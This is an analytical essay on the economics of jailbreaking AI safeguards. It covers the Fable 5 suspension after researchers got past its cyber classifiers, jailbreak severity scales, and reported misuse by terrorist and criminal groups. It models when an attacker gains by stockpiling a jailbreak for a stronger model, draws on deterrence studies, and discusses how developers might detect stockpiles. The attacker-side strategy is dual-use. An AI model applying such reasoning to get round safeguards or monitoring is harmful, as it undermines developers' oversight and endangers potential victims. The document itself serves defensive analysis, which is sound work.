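### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

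The known jailbreak that harmed its developer most may have been a minor one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that when the US government learned in June 2026 that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it restricted exports of Fable 5 and the related Mythos model. Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates Anthropic's announcement of the model's return to 30 June.

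People disagree about how serious the finding was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", and say only that the model's cyber abilities "reportedly" led the government to act. Anthropic argues in response that less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics.

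Anthropic has since published the categories that its cyber classifiers use. It classes requests to find vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and says it blocks many such requests only as a safety margin. On this account, the researchers got past blocks on low-risk requests, not blocks on dangerous ones. But Anthropic published the categories after the suspension, when it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

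Suspending Fable 5 ended every jailbreak of the model at once, including any that nobody had reported, but it also cut off every legitimate customer. Clymer and colleagues include restricting access as a last resort in their safety case, and the suspension shows how much a developer may lose, whether it restricts access by choice or on a government's orders.

If a report of a fairly minor jailbreak can take a product off the market, as this episode suggests, developers also have more reason to keep such reports confidential. An agreed way to tell minor jailbreaks from serious ones would reduce that risk, which was Anthropic's stated reason for proposing one.

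### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that included Amazon. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine a jailbreak's level. Capability gain compares the jailbreak with the attacker's existing tools, much as V does, and breadth measures how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little work it takes to turn the technique into a real attack, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

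If the capability gain is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. The example assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But a technique that takes months of specialist work is hard for anyone to find from scratch, while a confidential one may be easy. If a jailbreak is easy to find but only one trusted person is known to have found it, the rule seems to support both the highest score and the lowest.

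Anthropic can raise a rating above the calculated level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that a repair is unlikely soon. The scale has no separate score for how long a jailbreak will last, although this can affect V more than how easy the jailbreak was to find.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar draft called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, it is meant to give developers a common measure and help them see which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four measures, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft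 before then.

The Forum scores ease of discovery as 3 if anyone can look up the technique and use it, and as 0 if finding it requires special access, specialised infrastructure or heavy spending on computation. Its zero therefore depends on the attacker's resources, while Anthropic's depends on specialist time or confidentiality.

Both scales are sensible for deciding which repairs will stop the most people. They are less suitable for judging the danger from a state, because a well-resourced attacker can pay for the work of finding a jailbreak that scores zero for discovery. If the Forum's four scores count equally, a jailbreak with the maximum on the other three gets 9 points out of 12 when only such an attacker could find it, and 12 when anyone could. A developer mainly concerned about states should probably ignore the discovery score.

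### Known cases of misuse

Organised groups try to get past safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI systems for help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues refer to cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and states used them for cyberattacks, though at least one of their sources reports only allegations made in a lawsuit.

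A group that trains its members shares its results, so it is more like the team of attackers in the sceptics' example than a series of lone novices. It needs to find a jailbreak only once, and a member who fails can learn from one who succeeded. Bans also have less effect on a group that can buy new accounts from resellers.

Cases like these can't show how often safeguards work. They come to light because somebody got help, or at least tried hard enough for others to notice. People who gave up after three refusals, or who never tried because the defence had a good reputation, leave almost no trace. Researchers would need to know about both groups to estimate how many attackers uncertainty deters.

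### Why testers' costs differ from attackers' costs

Testers rarely face the penalties that a malicious user risks. FAR.AI's prices include only the fees for using the models, so they measure part of c and leave out K. In FAR.AI's cost model, finding and confirming one jailbreak on Grok 4.5 takes at least about 220 harmful requests. If SpaceXAI detected one such request in 100 and permanently banned the attacker, only about 11 per cent of attackers would get through all 220. But an attacker who could replace each banned account for a few dollars would lose two accounts on average and continue.

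The fees also exclude the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues warn that for anyone without the toolkit, the prices show which models are harder to break but not what a jailbreak would cost. The UK institute's hours similarly leave out the two years its staff had spent learning to attack such systems. A novice would need time to build the tools and learn the skills, unless somebody shared or sold them a finished jailbreak.

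Programmes that invite outside testers may miss some of the most capable people. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 requires a non-disclosure agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions to the bounty on the forum Hacker News. One user found the subject interesting but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". If skilled testers stay away, an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of a strong defence than the number of participants suggests.

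An attacker also needs answers that are correct and complete enough to use, while a tester can stop once the model complies. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less capable, which would have made usable answers harder to get, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve.

Some differences favour the attacker. The institute's staff and FAR.AI report their jailbreaks to the developer, so the jailbreaks may stop working soon afterwards. An attacker who spends the same seven hours and tells nobody may be able to use the result for much longer. FAR.AI adapted published techniques instead of copying them because it expected companies to have blocked the exact versions that circulate widely.

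## How people act when they do not know how strong a defence is

Attackers in the models use Bayes' rule to estimate their chances of success and stop when another attempt is no longer worth making. Real people misread failures, get frustrated and dislike unknown odds, so a hidden defence might work better or worse on them than the models predict. The most useful experiments studied professional hackers and drunk drivers, and none involved AI safeguards.

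### Warning hackers about decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment with over 130 professional red-team members, who attack computer networks to test them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far 123 of them got in a day. Each worked alone on an identical simulated network of 50 real computers. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but defeated every attack. The researchers also told about half of each group, with and without decoys, that "There may be deception on the network".

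| Group | People | Successful break-ins reported, average | Detected attacks on real machines with the most common exploit, average | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

People who faced decoys reported significantly fewer break-ins. They also took files less often, though that difference just missed statistical significance.

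The warning alone had no statistically significant effect. Warned people who faced no decoys did report fewer break-ins, but with about 30 people in each group, this could easily be chance, and the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Some of these participants blamed their failures on traps that didn't exist, and one complained that the network was "filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, and that a real one would have more odd faults for people to mistake for traps.

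The warning had more effect when there were decoys. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for unwarned participants, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants.

The participants who faced decoys without a warning produced about 3,000 failure messages from the most common exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group. The researchers think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. This fits the earlier point that Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Someone who has never considered that a machine might be fake treats each failure as a mistake to correct, and so keeps trying.

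That persistence is harmless when the target is a decoy, which never gives way, but dangerous when it is a safeguard that occasionally fails.

The study measured delay rather than deterrence. The researchers paid people to attack for the day, so participants had no reason to leave early, and they did not risk prison. They had only a day, but more than half said a typical job takes them a week or longer. The published analysis also leaves out non-significant comparisons, which makes it hard to judge how many of the significant ones arose by chance.

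*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception on the attacked computers themselves also kept people from finishing stealing data, and left them more confused and surprised. None of the participants knew about the deception, so this experiment can't show what effect warning them about it would add.

### Announcing checks or keeping them secret

Economists have studied the same choice in policing. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to work out how much a teacher should reveal about an exam.

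Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road. A driver gains $1 for each mile of speeding and pays a $20 fine for each mile where the police catch them. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine for speeding is $2 a mile, so nobody speeds. If they announce their positions, drivers obey the limit on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90.

With a fine of $5, announcing the positions becomes better than keeping them secret. The expected fine under secrecy is only 50 cents a mile, so drivers speed everywhere, whereas announcing the positions still prevents speeding on 10 miles. Announcing is also better if the fine stays at $20 and the gain from speeding rises to $3 a mile. If the gain rises to $30, neither policy deters speeding.

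Lazear concludes that teachers should announce exactly what the exam will cover if their students find learning hard, because such students may not study at all for an exam that could cover anything. The advice reverses for the same reason as in Mott and colleagues' model of deserting soldiers.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best to vary the intensity of enforcement at random. Suppose police can stop an average of 5 per cent of cars, but drivers keep to the speed limit only if they face at least a 10 per cent chance of being stopped. If the police spread the stops evenly, they deter nobody. If they instead stop 10 per cent of cars on half the days, and drivers know which days these are, they deter speeding on those days.

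This works the same way as the developer's partly informative report, with days in place of ratings, and it is also weaker when the prize is large. If drivers obeyed only when they faced a 50 per cent chance of a stop, the police could deter them on just one day in ten.

### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) tested predictable and unpredictable enforcement with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. In 2010 and 2011 they randomly assigned 147 police stations to hold evening checkpoints for drunk drivers and left 76 others as controls. Some of the 147 always used the road that the local police chief considered best for catching drunk drivers, on the best day of the week where possible. The rest rotated between the three best roads on random days. The crackdowns lasted one to three months, with up to three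 checkpoints a week.

Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35 per cent, counting the crackdown and the 90 days after it. The effect of fixed checkpoints was much smaller and not statistically significant. Deaths at night fell by 36 per cent in the rotating stations, but this estimate is less certain, and the difference from the fixed stations could be chance. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with reductions of 17 and 25 per cent, but according to the detailed results these figures are averages for both kinds of checkpoint.)

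Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At those stations, the number of drunk drivers caught per checkpoint fell by about 0.1 each week, compared with an overall average of 1.3. At the rotating stations, the number barely changed.

After the crackdown, the police held one more checkpoint on the second-best road, including at control stations. They caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers at stations that had rotated their checkpoints than at control stations. At stations with fixed checkpoints they caught 32 per cent fewer, although they had never checked that road before. The 32 per cent difference is not statistically significant on average, but it suggests that some drivers who met a checkpoint on one road began to suspect there were checkpoints on other roads.

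To explain these patterns, Banerjee and colleagues used a bandit model, in which each choice brings both a payoff and information. In the model, drivers decide each night whether to drive drunk and on which road, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule if they meet a checkpoint. According to the estimates, drivers changed their beliefs almost immediately about how often police checked the best and third-best roads. But they started out thinking that a crackdown had an even chance of ending within three nights, and hardly changed that belief. It may have come from earlier traffic campaigns, which senior officers said had consisted of only one or two checkpoints.

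The model reproduces the main results, so Bayesian learning may be a reasonable approximation for these drivers. But the researchers built Bayes' rule into the model and had no separate data to test it on. Some estimates are also very imprecise, including the one for how firmly drivers believed crackdowns are short.

Banerjee and colleagues then simulated the best way to use 20 checkpoints in 120 days.

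| What drivers believe at the start | Does the force announce the crackdown? | Best length | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beliefs estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 67% |
| The beliefs estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 72% |
| Accurate beliefs about police strategy | No | 20 days | 97% |
| Accurate beliefs about police strategy | Yes | More than 22 days | 100% |

In these simulations, drivers who understand the police strategy are easier to deter than drivers who underestimate it. This supports publishing the odds while keeping the result of each draw secret. The 100 per cent figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from extrapolating a model far beyond the conditions of the trial. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that announcements might tempt police to publicise crackdowns they never carry out, and that the public would come to expect this.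 A developer with a weak defence is similarly tempted to call it strong.

The drivers differ from a well-resourced attacker in how much they had to lose relative to what they could gain. The model's estimate of their loss from meeting a checkpoint is imprecise, but it is vastly larger than their gain from driving drunk. In the terms used here, K was very large compared with V, and under that condition even a small chance of detection deters people. Offenders with more to gain may adapt instead of stopping. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study of Chilean fish vendors, who learned to disguise illegal sales from inspectors, particularly when enforcement was intense.

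### Why unknown odds can deter

Suppose an attacker thinks the chance of a weak defence is equally likely to be any value between 15 and 55 per cent. In the game with one attempt, this attacker acts exactly like one who knows the chance is 35 per cent. Most people, however, treat the two situations differently.

*Ambiguity and legal compliance* (Barnum and Nagin, 2021) describes an experiment based on the work of Daniel Ellsberg. A player wins $50 by drawing a red ball from an urn and loses $40 by drawing a blue one. One urn holds 50 balls of each colour, while the other holds an unknown mixture, with every mixture equally likely. Both gambles are worth $5 on average, but people overwhelmingly prefer the urn with known odds, and some will pay to use it. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known.

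A simple way to add ambiguity aversion to the attacker's decision is to replace w with a cautious belief,

z × (lowest plausible w) + (1 − z) × (highest plausible w),

where z is the weight on the worst case for the attacker. If z is 0.8 and the range is 15 to 55 per cent, the cautious belief is 23 per cent. In the earlier example with a V of $100,000 and a K of $5,000, the cutoff w* was about 26 per cent. An attacker who used the average of 35 per cent would try, but the cautious one stays out. To attract the cautious attacker, a range of the same width would need an average of more than 38 per cent.

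Doubt about detection raises the cutoff itself. Suppose K is $5,000 because the attacker would lose $500,000 if caught and estimates a 1 per cent chance of this. If the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent, an attacker who puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case acts as if it were 1.6 per cent. This raises the effective K to $8,000 and w* to about 39 per cent.

Neither effect is enough to deter the attacker when V is $10 million. The cutoff is then about 0.3 per cent, or 0.4 per cent with the higher K, far below the cautious belief of 23 per cent. Even if the worst case the attacker considered was a defence that was certainly strong, ambiguity aversion would deter them only if they gave that case a weight of about 99.5 per cent.

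### When unknown odds encourage people

Ambiguity can also make people bolder. Barnum and Nagin describe a laboratory experiment on tax evasion by Casey and Scholz. When the chance of being caught was around 10 per cent, participants cheated less if that figure was vague, but when it was around 90 per cent, vagueness made them cheat more, presumably because it gave them some hope. Loughran and colleagues found the same pattern in 2011, using hypothetical choices by college students and data on serious adolescent offenders, although the latter didn't measure ambiguity directly.

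Barnum and Nagin explain this with a limit on the risk that a person will accept. Suppose a driver speeds only if the chance of a ticket seems below 30 per cent. If their estimates range from 15 to 25 per cent, they always speed. If the estimates range evenly from 0 to 40 per cent, a quarter of them are above 30 per cent, so the driver sometimes slows down. But if the average estimate is 40 per cent instead of 20, more spread puts some estimates below 30 per cent and encourages speeding. A Bayesian attacker would compare only the average with their risk limit, so this explanation assumes that people act on whichever estimate is in their mind at the time.

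Barnum and Nagin showed 1,147 American drivers three videos of a car speeding on a motorway. They asked the drivers how likely a ticket was, how sure they were of that estimate, and how likely they would be to speed themselves. Less certain drivers were generally less willing to speed, especially when they thought a ticket unlikely. The researchers randomised the circumstances in the videos but not how sure drivers felt, so the less certain drivers may simply have been more careful people. The survey also recorded only what drivers said they would do.

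According to Barnum and Nagin, a 2016 study by Pickett and colleagues found that a higher perceived chance of punishment deterred people but that ambiguity had no significant effect of its own. The study assumed that ambiguity works in the same direction at every level of risk, so opposite effects at different levels may have cancelled out. *Arrested Development* (2016) suggests that people's views of punishment may partly be intuitive judgements rather than careful estimates, in which case people might hardly notice the details of a company's enforcement policy.

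If the pattern does apply to AI misuse, it matters which probability a company keeps vague. Vagueness about monitoring and bans should tend to deter people, because the chance that a single attempt leads to serious punishment is usually low. But the chance that an attempt will fail is often high, and vagueness about that may encourage people who would otherwise consider the attempt hopeless. A company would therefore do better to publish convincing evidence that a safeguard is strong, but not how often anyone reviews suspicious conversations. However, this is an extrapolation from experiments on taxes and speeding, none of which involved getting past an AI safeguard.

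### Groups, states and automated attackers

Whether ambiguity aversion persists in an organisation depends partly on its cause. Barnum and Nagin distinguish doubt caused by a lack of information from a general tendency to feel unsure. A group can reduce the first kind by pooling what its members learn, and the second by giving the decision to someone comfortable with unknown odds. A group that runs many campaigns can also treat each as one bet among many, so the average result matters more than the worst case.

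States could be more cautious than this suggests. An official who fears blame for an exposed operation may refuse a gamble that would benefit the state on average, which has the same effect as a larger K. The hackers in the Tularosa study only played the part of a state-backed group. They worked separately, and their careers didn't depend on staying hidden.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that some advanced groups will find ways to recognise or avoid decoys. Only one of their participants correctly identified any, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys. He said the warning "really screwed with my head". In a team, a second person could have checked his suspicions.

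An automated attacker feels no fear or frustration, but it can still be misled. Decoys protected web applications from a Claude-based attacker without frightening it. Confusion may therefore carry over from people to programs better than deterrence does. The person running the program can still fear prison, but doesn't have to sit through the failures that wore down the human participants.

Automation also lets an attacker replace vague odds with evidence cheaply. The cautious attacker thought the chance of a weak defence was between 15 and 55 per cent. If each attempt has a one in five chance of succeeding against a weak defence, 20 independent failures lower that range to between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent. With c at $500 and K at $5,000, those failures cost $110,000, about 1 per cent of a $10 million prize. If the attacker doesn't know how often a weak defence fails, some ambiguity will remain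 for longer, but a program that can make thousands of attempts will reduce that too, unless the developer detects the program or changes the defence first.

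## When a capable attacker waits

The attackers described so far act as soon as an attempt is worthwhile. But an attacker with a working jailbreak may do better to save it, because it could be worth more on a later, more capable model. The developer therefore has incomplete information too, since it doesn't know which jailbreaks attackers hold. A safeguard with no publicly known jailbreak may already have been broken in private.

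### The best delay

A 2026 essay in the newsletter DL Science, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, offers a small model of this choice. An attacker has one jailbreak and uses it after Δ months. The chance that it still works by then is 2^(−Δ/h), where h is its half-life. It may stop working because the developer improves its classifiers, because someone else reports it, or because it fails on the next model. Meanwhile, the value of a working jailbreak grows to 1 + Δ/τ times its present value, where τ is the time in which model capability doubles. A jailbreak that would bring a criminal $100 today would bring $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The attacker chooses Δ to maximise

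U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Waiting pays as long as the value grows faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) a month, which slows over time because each doubling adds the same amount to a larger total. The chance of survival shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/h. Setting the two rates equal gives the best delay,

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ,

or zero if this is negative. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI models can complete.

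| Half-life h | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Value if it works | Expected value, compared with use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

If the jailbreak's half-life is below about 3 months, the attacker should use it at once. If the half-life is 12 months, they should wait 13 months, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then. The half-life is the hardest number to estimate, because how quickly companies fix reported jailbreaks doesn't show how long an unreported one lasts.

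The doubling time matters less. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could do was doubling every 8 months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. For a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months, the revision lengthens the best delay only from 9.3 months to 12.6. It affects short-lived jailbreaks more, because the minimum half-life that makes waiting worthwhile falls from 5.5 months to 3.3.

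### What changes the answer

The essay describes steady growth in value as a guess. If the value doubled every τ months instead, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). If h is longer than τ, this rises forever, so the attacker would wait indefinitely and never gain anything. If h is shorter than τ, the attacker should act at once. The first result can't describe a real attacker, but it shows how much the model depends on how the value grows.

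Real payoffs usually stop growing at some point. If a jailbreak can never be worth more than three times its present value, an attacker with a half-life of 12 months waits 8.6 months instead of 13. Someone who wants a single recipe that today's model can provide has no reason to wait.

Limited patience also shortens the wait. Suppose the attacker's plan has a half-life of 12 months because the group may break up or its leaders may lose interest. Combined with a jailbreak half-life of 12 months, this gives an effective half-life of 6 months, and the best delay falls to 4.4 months. A rival who might use up the same jailbreak at a random moment has the same effect.

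A rival who also plans ahead is worse for the attacker. Suppose two attackers know that they hold the same jailbreak and that it will stop working for both after the first use. If both plan to wait 13 months, either can gain by acting a day earlier. The same holds for every earlier date, so both use it immediately.

The essay also leaves out the attacker's alternatives, such as open-weight models. These trail the best guarded models by four to six months, according to an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its own evaluations in 2025. If the lag is one doubling time and value grows steadily, the guarded model is always one unit of value ahead. V then stays the same however long the attacker waits, while the jailbreak becomes less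 likely to work, so the attacker should use it at once, whatever its half-life. If value instead doubles with each doubling time, the gap doubles too, and waiting can still be worthwhile.

### Weapons that survive being used

In the essay's model, the attacker uses the jailbreak once. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, had already studied a secret cyber weapon that its owner might use repeatedly. The weapon's persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it, and its stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does. The potential gain from using it varies from year to year, so the owner does best to wait until the gain passes some threshold.

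In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. With a persistence of 0.8, a stealth of 0.1 and future gains discounted by 10 per cent a year, the owner should use the weapon on a 3 or higher. With a stealth of 0.8, the owner should use it every year. If the stakes instead double with each face of the die, from 1 to 32, the owner with a stealth of 0.1 should wait for a 5 or a 6.

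Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China, which stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan in 2010 while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in mines elsewhere, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for something more important.

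For AI safeguards, fast repair after an attack lowers stealth, which gives attackers a reason to save their best jailbreaks for a bigger prize. Changing the safeguards regularly, whether or not an attack has been seen, lowers persistence, which encourages attackers to act early. The developer should usually prefer early attacks, because they reach a less capable model and reveal the weakness.

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that Axelrod and Iliev ignore what the owner loses when the weapon is discovered, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned that its chancellor's phone was bugged. They prove that if this loss is included and gains stay constant or decline, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never. When gains move up and down at random, the best date to use it varies widely. But their simulation picks that date after the whole path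 of gains is known, which a real attacker can't do.

### How long secret software exploits last

Governments have long kept secret stocks of software exploits, which provide the closest data on how long a hidden attack lasts. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 vulnerabilities that had been unknown to the software's makers. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more, and that severe flaws didn't disappear any sooner than minor ones. According to CyberScoop, the share of these flaws that other people had also found was 0.87 per cent after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years.

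Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. More than one party had independently reported 12.7 per cent of the over 2,600 vulnerabilities they studied in browsers, Android and a widely used encryption library. The figure was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. Reported flaws may be easier to find than the ones governments keep secret, so these figures may be too high for the secret ones. Ablon and Bogart's figures may be too low, because they compared a private collection only with public disclosures. In a talk on the study, Ablon said it would be ideal to compare several private collections.

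Others had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities that a group called the Shadow Brokers took from the US National Security Agency's stockpile and published. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, since nobody outside the agency knows how much of the stockpile leaked.

These numbers matter for the US government's process for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws it has found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials acting in good faith would seldom choose to disclose them.

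The model's attacker would wait almost seven years if a flaw had a half-life of five years, roughly the median survival time that the DL Science essay takes from the RAND study. A software flaw can last that long if nobody rewrites the code around it. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, because AI companies replace their models much more often and a jailbreak has to keep working after every replacement.

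AI may also be shortening the lives of software exploits. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in one internal test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI also uses intensive automated testing to look for universal jailbreaks in its own safeguards. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, more searching leads attackers to use their secrets sooner, because someone else is more likely to find each one.

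### Whether the next model repays the wait

Models improve in steps, so an attacker with a jailbreak can decide whether to wait for a particular release before using it. Waiting is better if the chance that the jailbreak survives the release, multiplied by the factor by which its value grows, is more than 1.

OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests allow a rough check on whether an attacker gains by waiting. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent, so at most about one in five of the requests that got past Sol's refusals would have got past Astra's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard cyber challenges and Sol solved 34, or about 2.5 times as many for Astra. By these figures, an attacker who saved an average jailbreak from the tests for Astra would have achieved about half as much as by using it on Sol. An attacker would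 have gained by waiting only if the jailbreak had at least a 40 per cent chance of still working on Astra. A jailbreak that OpenAI had never seen might well have had that chance.

Counting solved challenges can badly understate how much an attacker who needs one difficult task done would gain by waiting for a stronger model. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An attacker who needed to break into this network would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Sol, but a great deal by waiting to jailbreak Astra.

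The attacker would have gained little by waiting longer. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a saving that hardly matters to a criminal group with millions to gain. The opportunity may also be short, because the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, after which an attacker could do the same job without a jailbreak. Saved jailbreaks are therefore probably most dangerous just after the release of a model that can do something valuable for the first time.

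The test shows what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak, but not how easy it would be to find one. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's statement that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its cyber functions. A saved jailbreak might not get past that verification.

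### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some capable attacker holds a working jailbreak for its system. It would notice nine attacks in ten. If anyone with a jailbreak used it at once, a year without a known attack would be good news. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone holds one would fall to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04.

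Suppose a holder has only a one in nine chance of attacking within the year. The developer would then see no attack 90 per cent of the time even if a holder existed, so a quiet year lowers the probability that one exists only from 30 per cent to 28. If any holder were certain to wait 13 months, 12 quiet months would not change that probability at all.

A developer who thinks both kinds of attacker equally likely ends the year believing there is about an 18 per cent chance that someone holds a jailbreak. But if someone does, there is now a 90 per cent chance that they are the patient kind, because an impatient attacker would probably have shown themselves. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn governments not to judge their own vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake.

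Time does help the developer in another way, because jailbreaks stop working whether or not anyone attacks. With a half-life of 12 months, half of the jailbreaks that attackers held at the start of the year no longer work at the end of it, though attackers may have found new ones in the meantime.

Attackers can also be quiet for reasons other than patience. The DL Science essay suggests that many people with the necessary skills haven't yet tried to jailbreak AI systems because the models are still too weak to be useful to them. These people have no jailbreaks today but could produce strong ones when a better model appears. Criminals who attack large numbers of targets may be satisfied with their existing tools. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, finds that such attackers update their tools slowly and choose easy additions.

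### Signs of a stockpile

The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving jailbreaks, but it offers no direct evidence. Several observations would help settle whether they are.

A burst of unrelated jailbreaks in the first days after a much more capable model came out would be one sign that attackers had been saving them. New models also attract more effort, which could produce a similar burst, so the developer would need to check whether the same jailbreaks worked on its older models. A saved jailbreak should usually work on those, since its owner must have developed it on an earlier model, but some new jailbreaks would work on them too.

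Old records could provide stronger evidence. An attacker who never tests a saved jailbreak can't know whether it still works, and each test leaves a record. When a developer catches a new jailbreak, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. A few small trials months before the first serious attack, perhaps repeated after each update to the safeguards, would strongly suggest that someone was maintaining a stockpile. Finding no trials would be weaker evidence against a stockpile, because the attacker may have tested on another company's model or the developer may have deleted the records. A leaked collection with dates, like the one from the National Security Agency, would be more conclusive.

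Developers can also estimate how many jailbreaks they don't know about, any of which an attacker could be saving. Herr and colleagues suggest that rediscovery rates could help estimate how many flaws a piece of software contains, and biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Suppose a company's own testers find 30 jailbreaks and outsiders independently find 20. If 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6 = 100, of which 56 are on neither list. If 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 and only 5 are on neither. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. In practice, both lists are likely to miss the hardest ones, which a patient attacker would most want to keep, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

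## Telling attackers from legitimate users

A company that hides a threshold does not know which of the people who cross it are attackers. Attackers are rare, and many innocent users do things that look suspicious. This limits how severely a company can punish suspicious activity and how much it can fairly keep secret.

### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker. A monitor flags 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags about 100 innocent users and, on average, 0.9 attackers. The probability that a flagged account is malicious is therefore

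0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 per cent. The monitor is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent users, but there are so many of them that its mistakes outnumber the attackers it catches by 111 to 1.

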